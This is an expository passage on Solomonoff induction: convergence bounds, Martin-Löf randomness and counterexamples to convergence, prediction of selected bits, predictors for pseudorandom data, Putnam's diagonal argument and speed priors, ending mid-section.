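Suppose someone repeatedly flips a fair coin and, before each flip, offers a slightly unfavourable bet that wins 1 point on heads and loses 1.000001 points on tails. M's forecasts fluctuate around one half without ever settling exactly there, so one might suspect that an agent who relies on them would accept the bet infinitely often.

Let the agent use normalised M, so that the two probabilities add up to 1, and accept whenever the expected gain is positive. If q is the predicted probability of heads, this means

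q × 1 − (1 − q) × 1.000001 > 0,

or q above 1.000001/2.000001, which is about 0.50000025. Every acceptance therefore requires an error of at least 2.5 × 10^−7 and adds at least 6.25 × 10^−14 to the total squared error. If the fair coin has weight 2^−20, the bound on the expected total is ½ × 20 × ln 2, or about 6.93. The expected number of acceptances is then at most

6.93 / (6.25 × 10^−14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^14.

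Because this number is finite, the agent accepts only finitely many bets with probability 1. The suspicion is wrong.

The limit gives very little practical assurance. At one flip per second, accepting 1.1 × 10^14 bets would take about 3.5 million years. Each accepted bet loses half a millionth of a point on average, so the limit allows an expected loss of about 55 million points.

The real number is probably far smaller. One rival hypothesis is that the coin has an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. After n fair flips, its weight relative to the fair-coin hypothesis is typically of order 1/√n, and so is the error in its forecast. It therefore shifts the combined forecast by about 1/n, which falls below the threshold after a few million flips. This is only one of infinitely many rivals, so the calculation gives a rough scale but does not replace the bound.

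The argument works only because the margin of a millionth is fixed. Errors of size 1/n have a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum. If the person offering the bet kept shrinking the margin as the flips went on, the squared-error bound would no longer rule out infinitely many acceptances, each at a smaller expected loss.

### Randomness of a single sequence

Solomonoff's theorem holds with probability 1, so it can fail on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever, and M's forecast for heads would then approach 1 instead of one half. This does not count as a mistake, because endless heads is not a typical sequence for a fair coin. A more demanding question is whether M converges on every typical sequence.

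Martin-Löf randomness supplies the notion of typicality, and M itself can define it. According to *Predictability and Randomness* (2024), Leonid Levin made the crucial connection in 1973. An infinite sequence ω is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure μ if and only if there is a finite constant c such that

M(x) ≤ c μ(x) for every prefix x of ω.

One can read M(x)/μ(x) as the capital of a gambler who starts with at most one unit, bets on each bit at the odds that μ sets, and divides the stakes according to M. Because M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, this strategy does at least as well, up to a constant factor, as any other strategy that comes from one. A sequence is random if none of these strategies can make an unlimited profit on it. If μ is a fair coin and every toss lands heads, M(x) stays above a positive constant while μ(x) is 2^−n after n tosses, so the capital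 grows like 2^n and the sequence is not random.

A sequence's randomness deficiency is the base-2 logarithm of the highest capital ever reached. A gambler at fair odds reaches 2^d units with probability at most 2^−d. Large deficiencies are therefore rare, and the random sequences together have probability 1.

Hutter (2003) asked in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability* whether M predicts well on all of these sequences, as one might expect because M defines them. A textbook had stated that it does. Hutter and Muchnik later reported errors in two published proofs.

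### A random sequence on which the forecasts never settle

Hutter and Muchnik answered the question by constructing a version of M that fails. They define a sequence α one bit at a time. Bit n is 0 if M assigns probability at most 2^−n to the previous bits followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. If the previous bits have probability at most 2^−(n−1), their two continuations cannot both exceed 2^−n, so the chosen continuation always has probability at most 2^−n. The sequence α is therefore Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, with c = 1.

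We can treat α as the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. As a computation raises its estimates of M, some provisional 0s in α turn into 1s, so the estimates of α can only go up. For any string x, let Q(x) be the length of the part of x's interval that lies below α. Because the estimates approach α from below, Q is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M has to include it.

Suppose α begins 101. After the first bit, every number whose expansion begins 11 lies above α, so Q(11) = 0 and Q gives a 0 probability 1. The same thing happens at every 0 in α, where a fair coin would give probability 1/2. Q alone is not universal, but the mixture

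M′(x) = (8/9) Q(x) + (1/9) M(x)

is, because it contains a fixed share of M. Consider a place n where α has a 0 followed by a 1. Before that 0, Q gives the bits so far a probability of at least 2^−(n+1), while M gives them at most 2^−(n−1), which is four times as much. With the weights 8/9 and 1/9, the forecast of M′ for the 0 is at least 8/(8 + 4) = 2/3. A quarter of the places in a random sequence have this pattern, so the forecasts never converge to one half.

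Milovanov gives a shorter version of the proof that takes α to be Chaitin's number, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The proof works for any Martin-Löf random number that a computation can approximate from below.

This failure occurs on a sequence, α, that a fair coin has probability zero of producing and that no program can print. The total log loss of M′ on α also stays within a constant of the fair coin's, because dominance prevents it from being much higher and the randomness of α prevents it from being much lower. The confident forecasts before some 0s must therefore be balanced by poor forecasts elsewhere. But the conclusion about the biased bet does not hold for α. If 0 means heads, an agent that relies on M′ accepts the bet infinitely often.

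Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture fails to converge on some sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. They argue by contradiction that if a mixture converged on the random sequence α, then removing half of the weight it gives to a semimeasure like Q would leave another universal mixture that gives too much probability to 1s along α. They show that this bias would make it possible to compress α, but a random sequence cannot be compressed. Because of the equivalence that Wood and colleagues proved, no choice of universal machine gives an M that converges on every random sequence.

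The failure extends beyond fair coins. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) generalised Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample to every computable measure whose forecasts stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. The die qualifies because its probabilities are always 1/6 and 5/6. Some version of M therefore never settles on these probabilities when predicting a certain record, even though that record passes every computable test for rolls of the die.

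A stricter definition of randomness removes the exceptions. Lattimore and Hutter cite a result of Kenshi Miyabe that every universal M converges on 2-random sequences, which pass even the tests one could carry out with a solution to the halting problem. Such a solution would be enough to compute α, so α is not 2-random. The exact boundary lies between the two definitions. In *Using almost-everywhere theorems from analysis to study randomness*, Miyabe, Nies and Zhang (2014) studied density randomness, which is slightly stronger than Martin-Löf randomness. They presented a proof that a sequence is density random exactly when the capital of every betting strategy in a certain class converges on it. These strategies are martingales, which keep all their capital in play. M divided by the fair-coin measure can lose capital along the way, so this equivalence does not by itself locate the boundary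 for M.

### Predictors that converge on every random sequence

Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a lower semicomputable semimeasure W whose forecasts, unlike those of M, converge to those of μ for every computable μ and every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for μ. W keeps the true measures and truncates the other hypotheses. Before a hypothesis may assign probability to strings of length n, its estimated probabilities for all strings of that length must add up to more than 1 − 1/n. A true measure eventually meets this requirement for every n. The troublesome Q has a total of only α, so it fails the requirement once n is large enough and gives probability zero to all longer strings. As the data grow, the only hypotheses besides true measures that still contribute are ever further down the list.

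Unlike M, W does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. It does dominate every computable measure, so Solomonoff's theorem applies to it, with worse constants. Hutter and Muchnik give the hypothesis at place i the weight w = i^−6 × 2^−i. For a source at place 1,000, ln(1/w) is about 735, while for M it is at most about 14 plus a constant. They found no rate of convergence for W on individual random sequences.

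Hutter and Muchnik's convergence proof uses a mixture D of all the computable measures, whose forecasts also converge on every random sequence. They described D as impossible to approximate even in the limit, although their final discussion states this only as a conjecture. *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that a mixture of all computable measures can be limit computable. Its method treats each machine's output as a series of increasingly precise claims about the probabilities of strings, and accepts the claims in stages as long as they are consistent. A machine that computes a measure keeps that measure. If a machine is faulty, the method accepts only finitely many of its claims, and a fixed rule then selects a computable measure that satisfies them. Every machine thus ends up with a computable measure, and nobody needs to know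 which machines are faulty. The post's author expects the same method to work with the weights in Hutter and Muchnik's proof, but leaves the detailed check to others.

This weakens one of the reasons for preferring M. The forecasts of M are themselves only limit computable, and the new mixture is a measure, with no missing probability. M's remaining advantage is its dominance over hypotheses that are not measures.

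Milovanov took a different approach and used a single hypothesis at a time. For a record x, his predictor selects the computable measure Q that minimises

3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x)

and forecasts with Q alone. One K(Q) and the logarithm together are the length of a two-part description of the data, first the theory and then the record encoded with its help. The other 2K(Q) is an extra penalty for complexity. Suppose the fair coin has a complexity of 20 bits and the die 50. The die starts with a handicap of 90 bits and gains 0.35 bits per roll, so on a typical record it overtakes the coin after about 257 rolls. From then on the predictor can name a short theory of the noise, which is what the objector on LessWrong had asked for.

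This provably works on every sequence that is random for the true measure P. P is always a candidate, and its score on such a sequence stays within a constant of −log₂ M(x). Any other Q scores at least 2K(Q) − log₂ M(x), up to a constant, so only finitely many measures are simple enough ever to be selected. If the sequence is not random for one of these, the gap between its score and P's grows without bound. Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987 that if a sequence is random for two computable measures, their forecasts on it converge to each other. The forecasts of the measures that remain in use therefore converge to P's.

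Milovanov also proved that the sum of squared errors is finite on every random sequence, but his bound on its expected value is on the order of K(P) × 2^(1.5K(P)). If K(P) is 20 bits, this is about 2 × 10^10 times a constant, while the bound for M is about 7. The exponential factor comes from a crude count of how many measures might in turn be the best explanation. He knows of no sequence on which that many are, and he leaves open whether a much better bound holds.

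All these predictors are uncomputable. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, constructed a computable one with a weaker guarantee. It combines all forecasters that can be written as primitive recursive programs, which always halt because the length of each loop is fixed before it starts, and weights them by past performance. It achieves the lowest possible long-run error rate on every Martin-Löf random sequence from a computable stationary ergodic source. For the die, that means a wrong guess on one roll in six. The statistics of such a source do not change over time and can be learned from almost any single long record. The guarantee covers only the average number of errors per roll, so the number of errors above the optimum can grow without limit as long as it becomes a negligible share of the rolls. Leshem also proved that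 no computable predictor can match all the others on every sequence. For each one, there is a computable sequence on which it is expected to get at least a third of the bits wrong, while some other computable predictor makes no errors.

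## Predictable bits among arbitrary ones

In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11 00 …, the first bit of each pair is arbitrary and the second copies it. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, wrote that any child would soon predict the copied bits, but that nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictor would. The convergence theorem for random sources doesn't answer this question, because the sequence as a whole need not come from a computable measure. Hutter connected the problem to AIXI, whose observations may include complicated information that is irrelevant to its rewards.

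Dominance limits M's total loss, but that loss can be split between the odd bits and their copies in different ways. Suppose a hypothesis with a 20-bit codeword treats the odd bits as coin flips and copies each one to the next place. It gives the first 1,000 pairs probability 2^−1,000, so M loses at most 1,020 bits on them. If the odd bits really are coin flips, M's expected loss on them is at least 1,000 bits, which leaves an expected loss of at most 20 bits on the copies. But if M loses only 600 bits on the odd bits, the bound allows a loss of 420 bits on the copies.

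In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) motivated the problem with a practical example, online classification. A learner receives an input such as the image of a character, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. Writing the inputs and labels as a single sequence turns this into sequence prediction. Only errors on the labels matter, and the labels may follow a fairly simple rule even if no computable measure describes the images.

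### Why normalised M learns the rule

Lattimore and colleagues represent a rule as a computable function that takes the bits so far and returns 0, 1 or no prediction. The function must be total, meaning that it returns one of these answers for every string. If each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, the rule returns the last bit after an odd number of bits and makes no prediction otherwise. Their theorem applies to any sequence that agrees with all of a rule's predictions. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions along the sequence, the probability that normalised M assigns to the correct bit converges to 1 at the positions where the rule makes a prediction. The theorem does not cover the other bits.

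Let x be the data before a selected position, r the right bit and s the wrong one. Normalised M gives the wrong bit a probability of at most M(xs)/M(xr), so we have to prove that this ratio goes to zero.

Consider the programs that print xs. One can modify the universal machine so that it checks each output bit against the rule and halts at the first violation. A program for xs now halts as soon as it has printed xs, and reading more input can't change the result. The programs that break the rule have therefore become self-delimiting. Their weights define a lower semicomputable set of probabilities over finite strings, with a total of at most 1, so M(xs) is at most a constant times 2^−K(xs). Flipping the last bit of a string changes its complexity by no more than a constant. The ratio is therefore at most a constant times

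2^−K(xr) / M(xr).

The numerator is the approximate weight of programs that print xr and halt, while the denominator also includes programs that print xr and continue. Along a row of zeros, the denominator stays above a positive constant, but the numerator falls to about 2^−K(n), because a program that halts has to contain the number of zeros. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that the ratio goes to zero along every infinite sequence, which completes the proof. (The last line of the proof in the online version of the paper gives the limit for the wrong bit as 1, a misprint for 0.)

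Lempp and his colleagues did not publish their proof, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version in 2026. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's own error bounds imply the same convergence without that proof.

The proof needs a total rule because the machine must be able to find the first violation. Lattimore and colleagues relax this requirement slightly, allowing rules that return an answer on every prefix of the actual sequence but may run forever on other strings. For example, the data may consist of programs, each followed by the first bit of its output, as long as every program prints something. Normalised M learns to predict those output bits.

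Lattimore and colleagues could not extend their theorem to rules that abstain by running forever. They suspected that it fails for such rules, but left the question open. One example uses the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A rule can run the nth program and predict 1 if it halts, which predicts every 1 correctly and gives no answer for any 0. No rule that always halts can predict exactly the 1s, since that would solve the halting problem.

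### How unnormalised M can fail

Without normalisation, M can fail to predict even repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it, but M's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1. They did this by finding strings after which M assigns almost no probability to either continuation.

A short program can start with the empty string and run the computation that approximates M from below. Whenever the estimate for one of the string's two one-bit continuations rises above 2^−100, the program appends and prints the other bit. Each step discards more than 2^−100 of the probability, so there are fewer than 2^100 steps. The program therefore stops printing at some string z whose two continuations have a combined probability of at most 2^−99. However, z itself is quite probable, because the program needs only the number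 100 and some fixed instructions. If that takes 15 bits, M(z) is at least about 2^−15, and the two continuations together account for at most about 2^−84 of M(z). The rest belongs to programs that print nothing after z, including this one, which runs forever without either estimate rising above 2^−100.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many strings of this kind, each extreme enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier ones on the forecast. They then write every bit twice, which changes the relevant probabilities by constant factors at most. M therefore still loses at least a fixed fraction of its probability just before the copied bit at infinitely many even positions.

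Normalisation doesn't change the ratio between the two bits' probabilities, so it doesn't change which bit is more probable. Since normalised M's probability for the right bit converges to 1, M itself must eventually rank the right bit first at every selected position. A forecaster who only has to name the likelier bit can therefore use M without normalising it. Lattimore and colleagues add that M's probability for the right bit never falls below some positive constant.

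They say that none of their results depends on the choice of universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use a broader definition, which admits every lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. They expect the failure to occur for some of these semimeasures but not all.

### The total error on selected bits

If a k-bit program prints the whole sequence, the probabilities that M gives to the wrong bits add up to at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k, plus a constant. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total error on selected bits has a similar bound, proportional to the complexity of the rule. In October 2026, Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that it doesn't.

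For repeated bits, the size of the error follows from the argument above. Let y be the string of odd bits so far. A self-delimiting program for y can print each of its bits twice but get the last copy wrong, so the wrong continuation has a probability of at least a constant times 2^−K(y). Doubling the bits, or removing the duplicates, changes M(y) by no more than a constant factor. Normalised M's error on the latest copy is therefore

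2^−K(y) / M(y),

up to a constant factor. If the odd bits are all zeros, the errors are about 2^−K(n) and have a finite sum. The sum is also finite if the odd bits are Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, by a lemma of Joseph Miller and Liang Yu.

Some sequences that are neither computable nor random behave worse. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, proved that this ratio can have an infinite sum along a single sequence. If that sequence supplies the odd bits, normalised M's total error on the copies is infinite, although the individual errors tend to zero. The odd bits can even record which numbers belong to a set whose members a program can list, though the program cannot always confirm that a number is missing.

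The proof uses a game on the tree of binary strings. A Mathematician places weights totaling at most 1 on the strings, and an Adversary sends one unit of flow down the branches. The weights represent 2^−K(y), and the flow represents M(y). Neither player may reduce an amount. The Mathematician tries to make the ratios of weight to flow add up to a large sum along some path.

To get a sum above 1, she puts 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00. If the Adversary sends less than 1/2 to 0, both ratios exceed 1/2 and she wins. If he sends more than 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1, so she wins by putting her other 1/2 on it. If he sends exactly 1/2, he must pass it all on to 00. She then puts 1/2 on 01, which can receive at most 1/2, and gets a sum of at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4. Andreev and Kumok repeat a more elaborate version of this threat to push the sum above any number.

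The Adversary loses because he has to commit flow before he knows where the later weights will go. If he knew all the weights in advance, he could divide the flow at each branch in proportion to the weight beyond it, and no sum would exceed 1. M is similarly constrained because its estimates can only rise.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov measured how fast the total grows. For a suitable rule and suitable strings of length N, the total error is at least a constant times

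log N / (log log N)².

This lower bound grows without limit, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is only about 1.8 when N is 2^64 and about 10 when N is 2^1024. The paper also proves that the total can't grow faster than (log N)² (log log N)², up to a factor that depends on the rule.

The sum of the squared errors does have a finite bound, and the proof uses a better strategy for the Adversary. Whenever a path has C places where the weight exceeds 1/C of the flow, he sends just enough extra flow down it to bring one of them back to the limit. Extra flow of δ reduces the excess weight by δ/C at each of the C places, or by δ in total. Since the Mathematician has at most one unit of weight, the Adversary never needs more than one unit of flow.

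He can combine such responses for different values of C to keep the number of places with a ratio above 2^−i below about i² × 2^i on every path. Ratios between 2^−i and twice that then add at most about 2i² to the sum, which gives no finite bound over all i. They add at most about 4i² × 2^−i to the sum of squares, and these amounts have a finite total over all i. Normalised M therefore makes only finitely many errors above any fixed size on the selected bits.

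The guaranteed number can still be enormous. For a rule with a k-bit program, the bound on the sum of squares is on the order of k⁴ × 4^k. The exponential factor arises because M gives the Adversary's flow for that rule a weight of only about 2^−k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound polynomial in k is possible for general patterns.

### Better bounds for classification

A polynomial bound is known for classifiers that assign each input a label of 0 or 1 within a fixed computable time limit. If the classifier has a k-bit program, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most on the order of k³ (log k)⁴, whatever the input strings are. For k = 20 and without the constant factors, this is about 2.8 million, compared with about 1.8 × 10^17 for general patterns.

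The improvement comes from considering all the candidate classifiers together. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits. Whenever the correct label for an input differs from the one most remaining candidates give, it eliminates at least half of them, so this can happen fewer than k times. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use this to replace about 2^k separate rules with k groups, each of which follows the majority among the candidates not yet covered. The argument works because all classifiers predict at the same positions, just after an input, whereas general rules may predict at different positions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also have a similar result for labels of any fixed length, but not for labels of arbitrary length.

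Even here, the sum of the errors themselves can exceed any limit, for example when a classifier labels every input 0 and someone chooses the inputs to make M predict badly.

The problem disappears if the predictor doesn't have to assign probabilities to the inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider an online version of M in which programs receive the inputs and print only the labels, much as AIXI's model of its environment receives the agent's own actions. An ordinary M has to assign a probability to every bit of a film before it reaches the label, whereas in the online version the arrival of a film leaves the probability unchanged. The log losses on the labels then add up to the loss on the whole record, and the total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 14 plus the constant for a 20-bit classifier.

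One can measure the complexity of a string's even bits by the length of the shortest program that predicts each of them from the bits before it, and do the same for the odd bits. However, according to *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (2025), these two complexities can add up to much more than the complexity of the whole string. A sequence may even fail to be random when the failure can't be attributed to either its odd bits or its even bits.

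### Rules that give only probabilities

A rule might make the odd bits fair coin flips and leave the even bits to an adversary. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether normalised M also learns computable rules of this kind. Their proof doesn't carry over, because it works by collecting the programs whose output breaks the rule, and a fair coin flip can give either value.

In *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*, Scott Garrabrant asked about this combination, with an adversary who sees all earlier bits and may choose in an uncomputable way. He also asked whether M's forecast converges to r in a simpler case, where a coin lands 1 with a probability r that no program can compute.

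One reply pointed to Laplace's rule, which is computable and whose forecasts converge to r. The rule's log loss exceeds the loss from knowing r by an amount that grows like half of log₂ n and reaches about ten bits after a million flips. The reply guessed that this difference would stay bounded. Because it doesn't, dominance over Laplace's rule doesn't directly prove convergence.

Solomonoff's theorem is nevertheless enough to answer the question for almost every r. Laplace's rule gives the forecasts of a computable measure that draws a bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and then repeatedly flips a coin with that bias. On data from this measure, M's forecasts converge with probability 1 to those of Laplace's rule, which converge to the bias. The same must therefore be true for almost every fixed bias. Almost every bias is uncomputable, because there are only countably many programs. Any exceptions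 to the convergence have total probability zero when the bias is drawn uniformly.

When coin flips on the odd bits alternate with an adversary's bits on the even ones, dominance does not obviously bound M's excess loss on the coin flips. The bound would follow if M dominated a hypothesis that uses the coin's probabilities on the odd bits and copies M's own forecasts on the even ones, because the copied forecasts would cancel when the two are compared. But M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable, so this hypothesis may not be among those that M dominates.

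### Predictors that abstain

Garrabrant's *Subsequence Induction (draft)* builds the comparison into the predictor. The predictor combines machines that may abstain, and treats an abstaining machine as if it had made the combined forecast. Commenters recognised this as the standard method for "sleeping experts", a setting in online learning where advisers predict only some of the time.

The draft omits the proof, which is short. The machines start with weights that add up to at most 1, and the combined forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts from the machines that predict the next bit. When that bit arrives, each of these machines has its weight multiplied by the probability it gave the bit, divided by the probability the combined forecast gave it. The other weights don't change. The total weight therefore stays the same, so no machine's weight can exceed 1. It follows that a machine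 with starting weight 2^−10 can have a total log loss at most 10 bits lower than the combined forecast's, counting only the positions where the machine makes a prediction. If that machine copies the preceding bit at every even position, the combined forecast's total error on the copies is at most 10 ln 2, or about 6.9, whatever the odd bits are.

The guarantee also covers machines that give probabilities, such as one half for every odd bit. But Garrabrant's predictor includes only machines that produce their forecasts within a time limit, so it is not a version of M.

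*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) allows more general partial rules. An incomplete model is a set of probability measures that share some feature, such as giving each of three possible observations a probability of at least 0.1. This example could describe a sensor that replaces its reading with a random one three times in ten. Given any countable list of such models that meet a technical condition, Kosoy constructs a forecaster that converges, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true source satisfies. This holds even if the source reacts to the forecasts. The method resembles a betting market whose prices prevent the gamblers from making a profit as a group. It also covers predictions further ahead, for instance that the two bits of a pair several steps in the future will match.

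*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) comes closest to the original question. A reflective oracle provides information about the output probabilities of machines that can themselves consult the oracle, and it randomises in borderline cases where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With such an oracle, a predictor can dominate every hypothesis in its class while its own forecasts remain available for building further hypotheses. The class therefore contains the hypothesis that M seems to lack, which follows a rule on the bits the rule predicts and copies the predictor on all the others.

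Dominance now gives the result directly. If a rule has a 50-bit description, then, ignoring the constant, the expected squared differences between the predictor's forecasts and the rule's probabilities add up to at most 17.3, the same limit as for a die with a 50-bit program. The total error is also finite for rules that fix the selected bits outright. Kusum's predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, even one with no source. For example, if it makes enough forecasts between 60 and 70 per cent, and those near either end of the range are given less weight, the proportion followed by a 1 ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it.

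Kusum notes that this leaves the question open for the ordinary predictor, normalised M. Nobody has proved that its forecasts converge to one half on coin flips when an adversary chooses the bits in between, or found an adversary who can prevent that convergence.

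## Pseudorandom data and limits on computing time

A program adds the same weight to M whether it prints its output in a second or in a trillion years. This matters most for pseudorandom data. M learns to predict such data, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, fast predictors cannot predict it better than chance.

### How a short seed imitates coin flips

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a seed of k random bits into a much longer string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which uses tests that run in polynomial time (their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k). For every such test, the gap between the probability that it accepts the generator's output and the probability that it accepts coin flips must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every further power as k grows. The paper's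 example is the programming library Jax, which makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a block cipher, using the seed as the key.

Given enough time, a test can always distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from coin flips. A 256-bit seed has 2^256 possible values, so the generator can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. The test runs the generator on every seed and accepts a string if it matches one of the outputs. It almost never accepts coin flips, but at 10^18 seeds per second it would take about 4 × 10^51 years.

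Cryptographers assume that good generators allow no shortcut. This amounts to assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Given the output for a random input, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a matching input with more than negligible probability. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. The definition describes what happens as k grows, so for a particular cipher with a 256-bit key we must also assume that no feasible attack breaks it.

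Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that resisting every fast test is equivalent to having an unpredictable next bit. If a fast predictor guessed the next bit noticeably more often than half the time, counting its successes would be a fast test. For the converse, suppose a test accepts million-bit outputs with a probability 0.01 higher than it accepts coin flips. Replacing the output's bits with coin flips one at a time, starting from the end, removes the whole difference in a million steps, so at least one step lowers the probability of acceptance by 10^−8 or more. To predict the bit replaced at that step, a predictor guesses it at random, fills the later positions with coin flips and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test accepts and reverses it otherwise. This prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 10^−8. For a fixed difference of 0.01, the advantage is inversely proportional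 to the length of the output, so it is not negligible in the sense of the definition.

### A generator with a 256-bit seed

Suppose a generator's program is 2,000 bits long, takes a 256-bit seed and can print indefinitely. A program containing both the generator and the seed is 2,256 bits long and adds 2^−2256 to M(x) for every prefix x of its output. The copying program, which represents coin flips, adds about 2^−n to M(x) for any n-bit string x. If we ignore the length of the copying instruction, which depends on the machine, the two contributions are equal at n = 2,256. Each further bit halves the contribution of coin flips relative to that of the generator.

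Much earlier, after a little more than 256 bits, probably only one seed still fits the data, and an observer who already knew the generator could predict everything that follows. With M, the generator also has to be inferred from the data, and after 256 bits M still assigns coin flips about 2^2000 times as much probability as the generator.

If no other hypothesis matters, M gives the correct next bit a probability of about 0.5005 after 2,246 bits, 0.75 after 2,256 and 0.9995 after 2,266. The bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov quote for computable sequences limits M's total error over all time to 2,256 × ln 2, or about 1,564, plus a constant. The bound follows from dominance, which limits M's total log loss. A bit that M predicted with probability p adds 1 − p to the error and −ln p to the log loss, and 1 − p is never larger than −ln p. The two-hypothesis calculation gives a smaller total error,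 about 1,128, because each of the first 2,256 bits adds about one half, while the bound allows 0.69 per bit. A fast predictor without the seed keeps giving the correct bit a probability near one half, so its total error after a million bits is about 500,000.

Finzi and colleagues measure how much information pseudorandom data contain for an observer with limited time. From all probabilistic models that run within the time limit, they choose the one that minimises the length of the model's program plus the expected length of the data when encoded with the model. They call the first length the epiplexity of the data and the second the time-bounded entropy. They proved that if no polynomial-time test can distinguish a generator's output from random bits with an advantage greater than ε, then n bits of that output have a time-bounded entropy above n − 2 − nε and an epiplexity of at most nε plus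 a constant. To this observer, a million pseudorandom bits are therefore about a million bits of noise with almost nothing to learn, although their Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 2,256 bits.

An admissible model here must be able to calculate the probability of any string within the time limit, as well as produce samples. The generator with a random seed does not qualify, because a fast calculation of its probabilities would distinguish its output from coin flips, which pseudorandomness rules out.

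### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, however much time it takes. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg explains, Putnam set two conditions for a universal method and showed that they are incompatible. The method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should be computable, since otherwise it would hardly count as a method.

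Given any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by running p on the bits so far and choosing the next bit that p considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because p is. But p never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so its forecasts can't converge to the correct bits, and its log loss grows by at least one bit per step. A program that prints the sequence would predict it without any loss.

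For Laplace's rule, the construction produces the sequence 010101…. Before any data, the rule gives both bits probability 1/2, so the construction outputs 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the construction outputs 1, which restores the tie. Laplace's rule therefore never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

A program that can only approximate p's probabilities can't always determine whether one of them is exactly one half. Leshem solves this by computing each probability to within 1/6 and choosing the bit that looks less likely, so his version guarantees an error rate of one third instead of one half. The argument doesn't apply to M because M is not computable, and neither is the sequence that the construction would build against it.

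Putnam's result needs no unproved assumption and applies to predictors with any computable running time, whereas a predictor with enough time to search all of a generator's seeds can predict its output. But the diagonal construction builds a sequence against one particular predictor, and a slightly slower predictor can carry out the same construction and get every bit right. A good generator's output is hard for all fast predictors to predict, though only on average over its seeds. For any single seed, some fast predictor has that seed built in and makes no errors.

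### Competing with a smaller class

A computable predictor can still compete with a more limited class of rivals. Leshem's predictor, which combines all primitive recursive forecasters, has a guarantee for every sequence, even one with no random source. In N bits, its expected number of errors exceeds that of the forecaster at place e in the list by at most

2^e + C√N (1 + log(e + 2)),

where C is a fixed constant. For any given forecaster, the excess per bit therefore tends to zero. The term 2^e arises because the predictor brings in the forecasters gradually, adding the one at place e after 2^e − 1 bits.

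The diagonal argument shows that this predictor is not itself primitive recursive. If it were, the sequence built against it would be too, and a forecaster on the list would predict that sequence perfectly.

Leshem also proved that the predictor achieves the best possible long-run error rate when a primitive recursive schedule switches among finitely many independent stationary ergodic sources. The predictor doesn't need to be given the schedule. On some sequences, every predictor with a finite memory gets half the bits wrong, while primitive recursive forecasters can reduce the error rate to any chosen positive fraction.

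The generator's output from a fixed seed is primitive recursive, so the predictor's error rate on it tends to zero. However, if the list orders programs by length, a program of 2,256 bits is at around position 2^2256. The predictor would include it in the calculation only after about 2^(2^2256) bits, and until then the bound gives no useful comparison with that program.

### Charging for running time

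Leonid Levin's complexity measure Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. If the generator needs 1,000 steps per bit, it prints a million bits in 10^9 steps, which cost about 30 bits. The output's Kt is then at most about 2,286. A program that needed 2^1000 steps would pay 1,000 bits for its running time, but the generator pays very little.

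In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a predictor, the speed prior. It is based on a search that runs in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of length ℓ up to i for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so each additional bit of length halves a program's time. The prior favours data that programs print in early phases. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan, Hutter and Leike showed that a program's contribution to Schmidhuber's prior is 2^(−2ℓ(p))/t(p, x), up to a constant factor. They proposed a variant, S_Kt, in which the contribution is 2^(−ℓ(p))/t(p, x).

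Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate in *The New AI* that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time t must be at most inversely proportional to t. For S_Kt, this follows because every program for such data runs for longer than t, and the weights 2^−ℓ(p) of the relevant programs add up to at most 1.

In the example, let the copying program take one step per bit. The weights after n bits, up to constants, are as follows.

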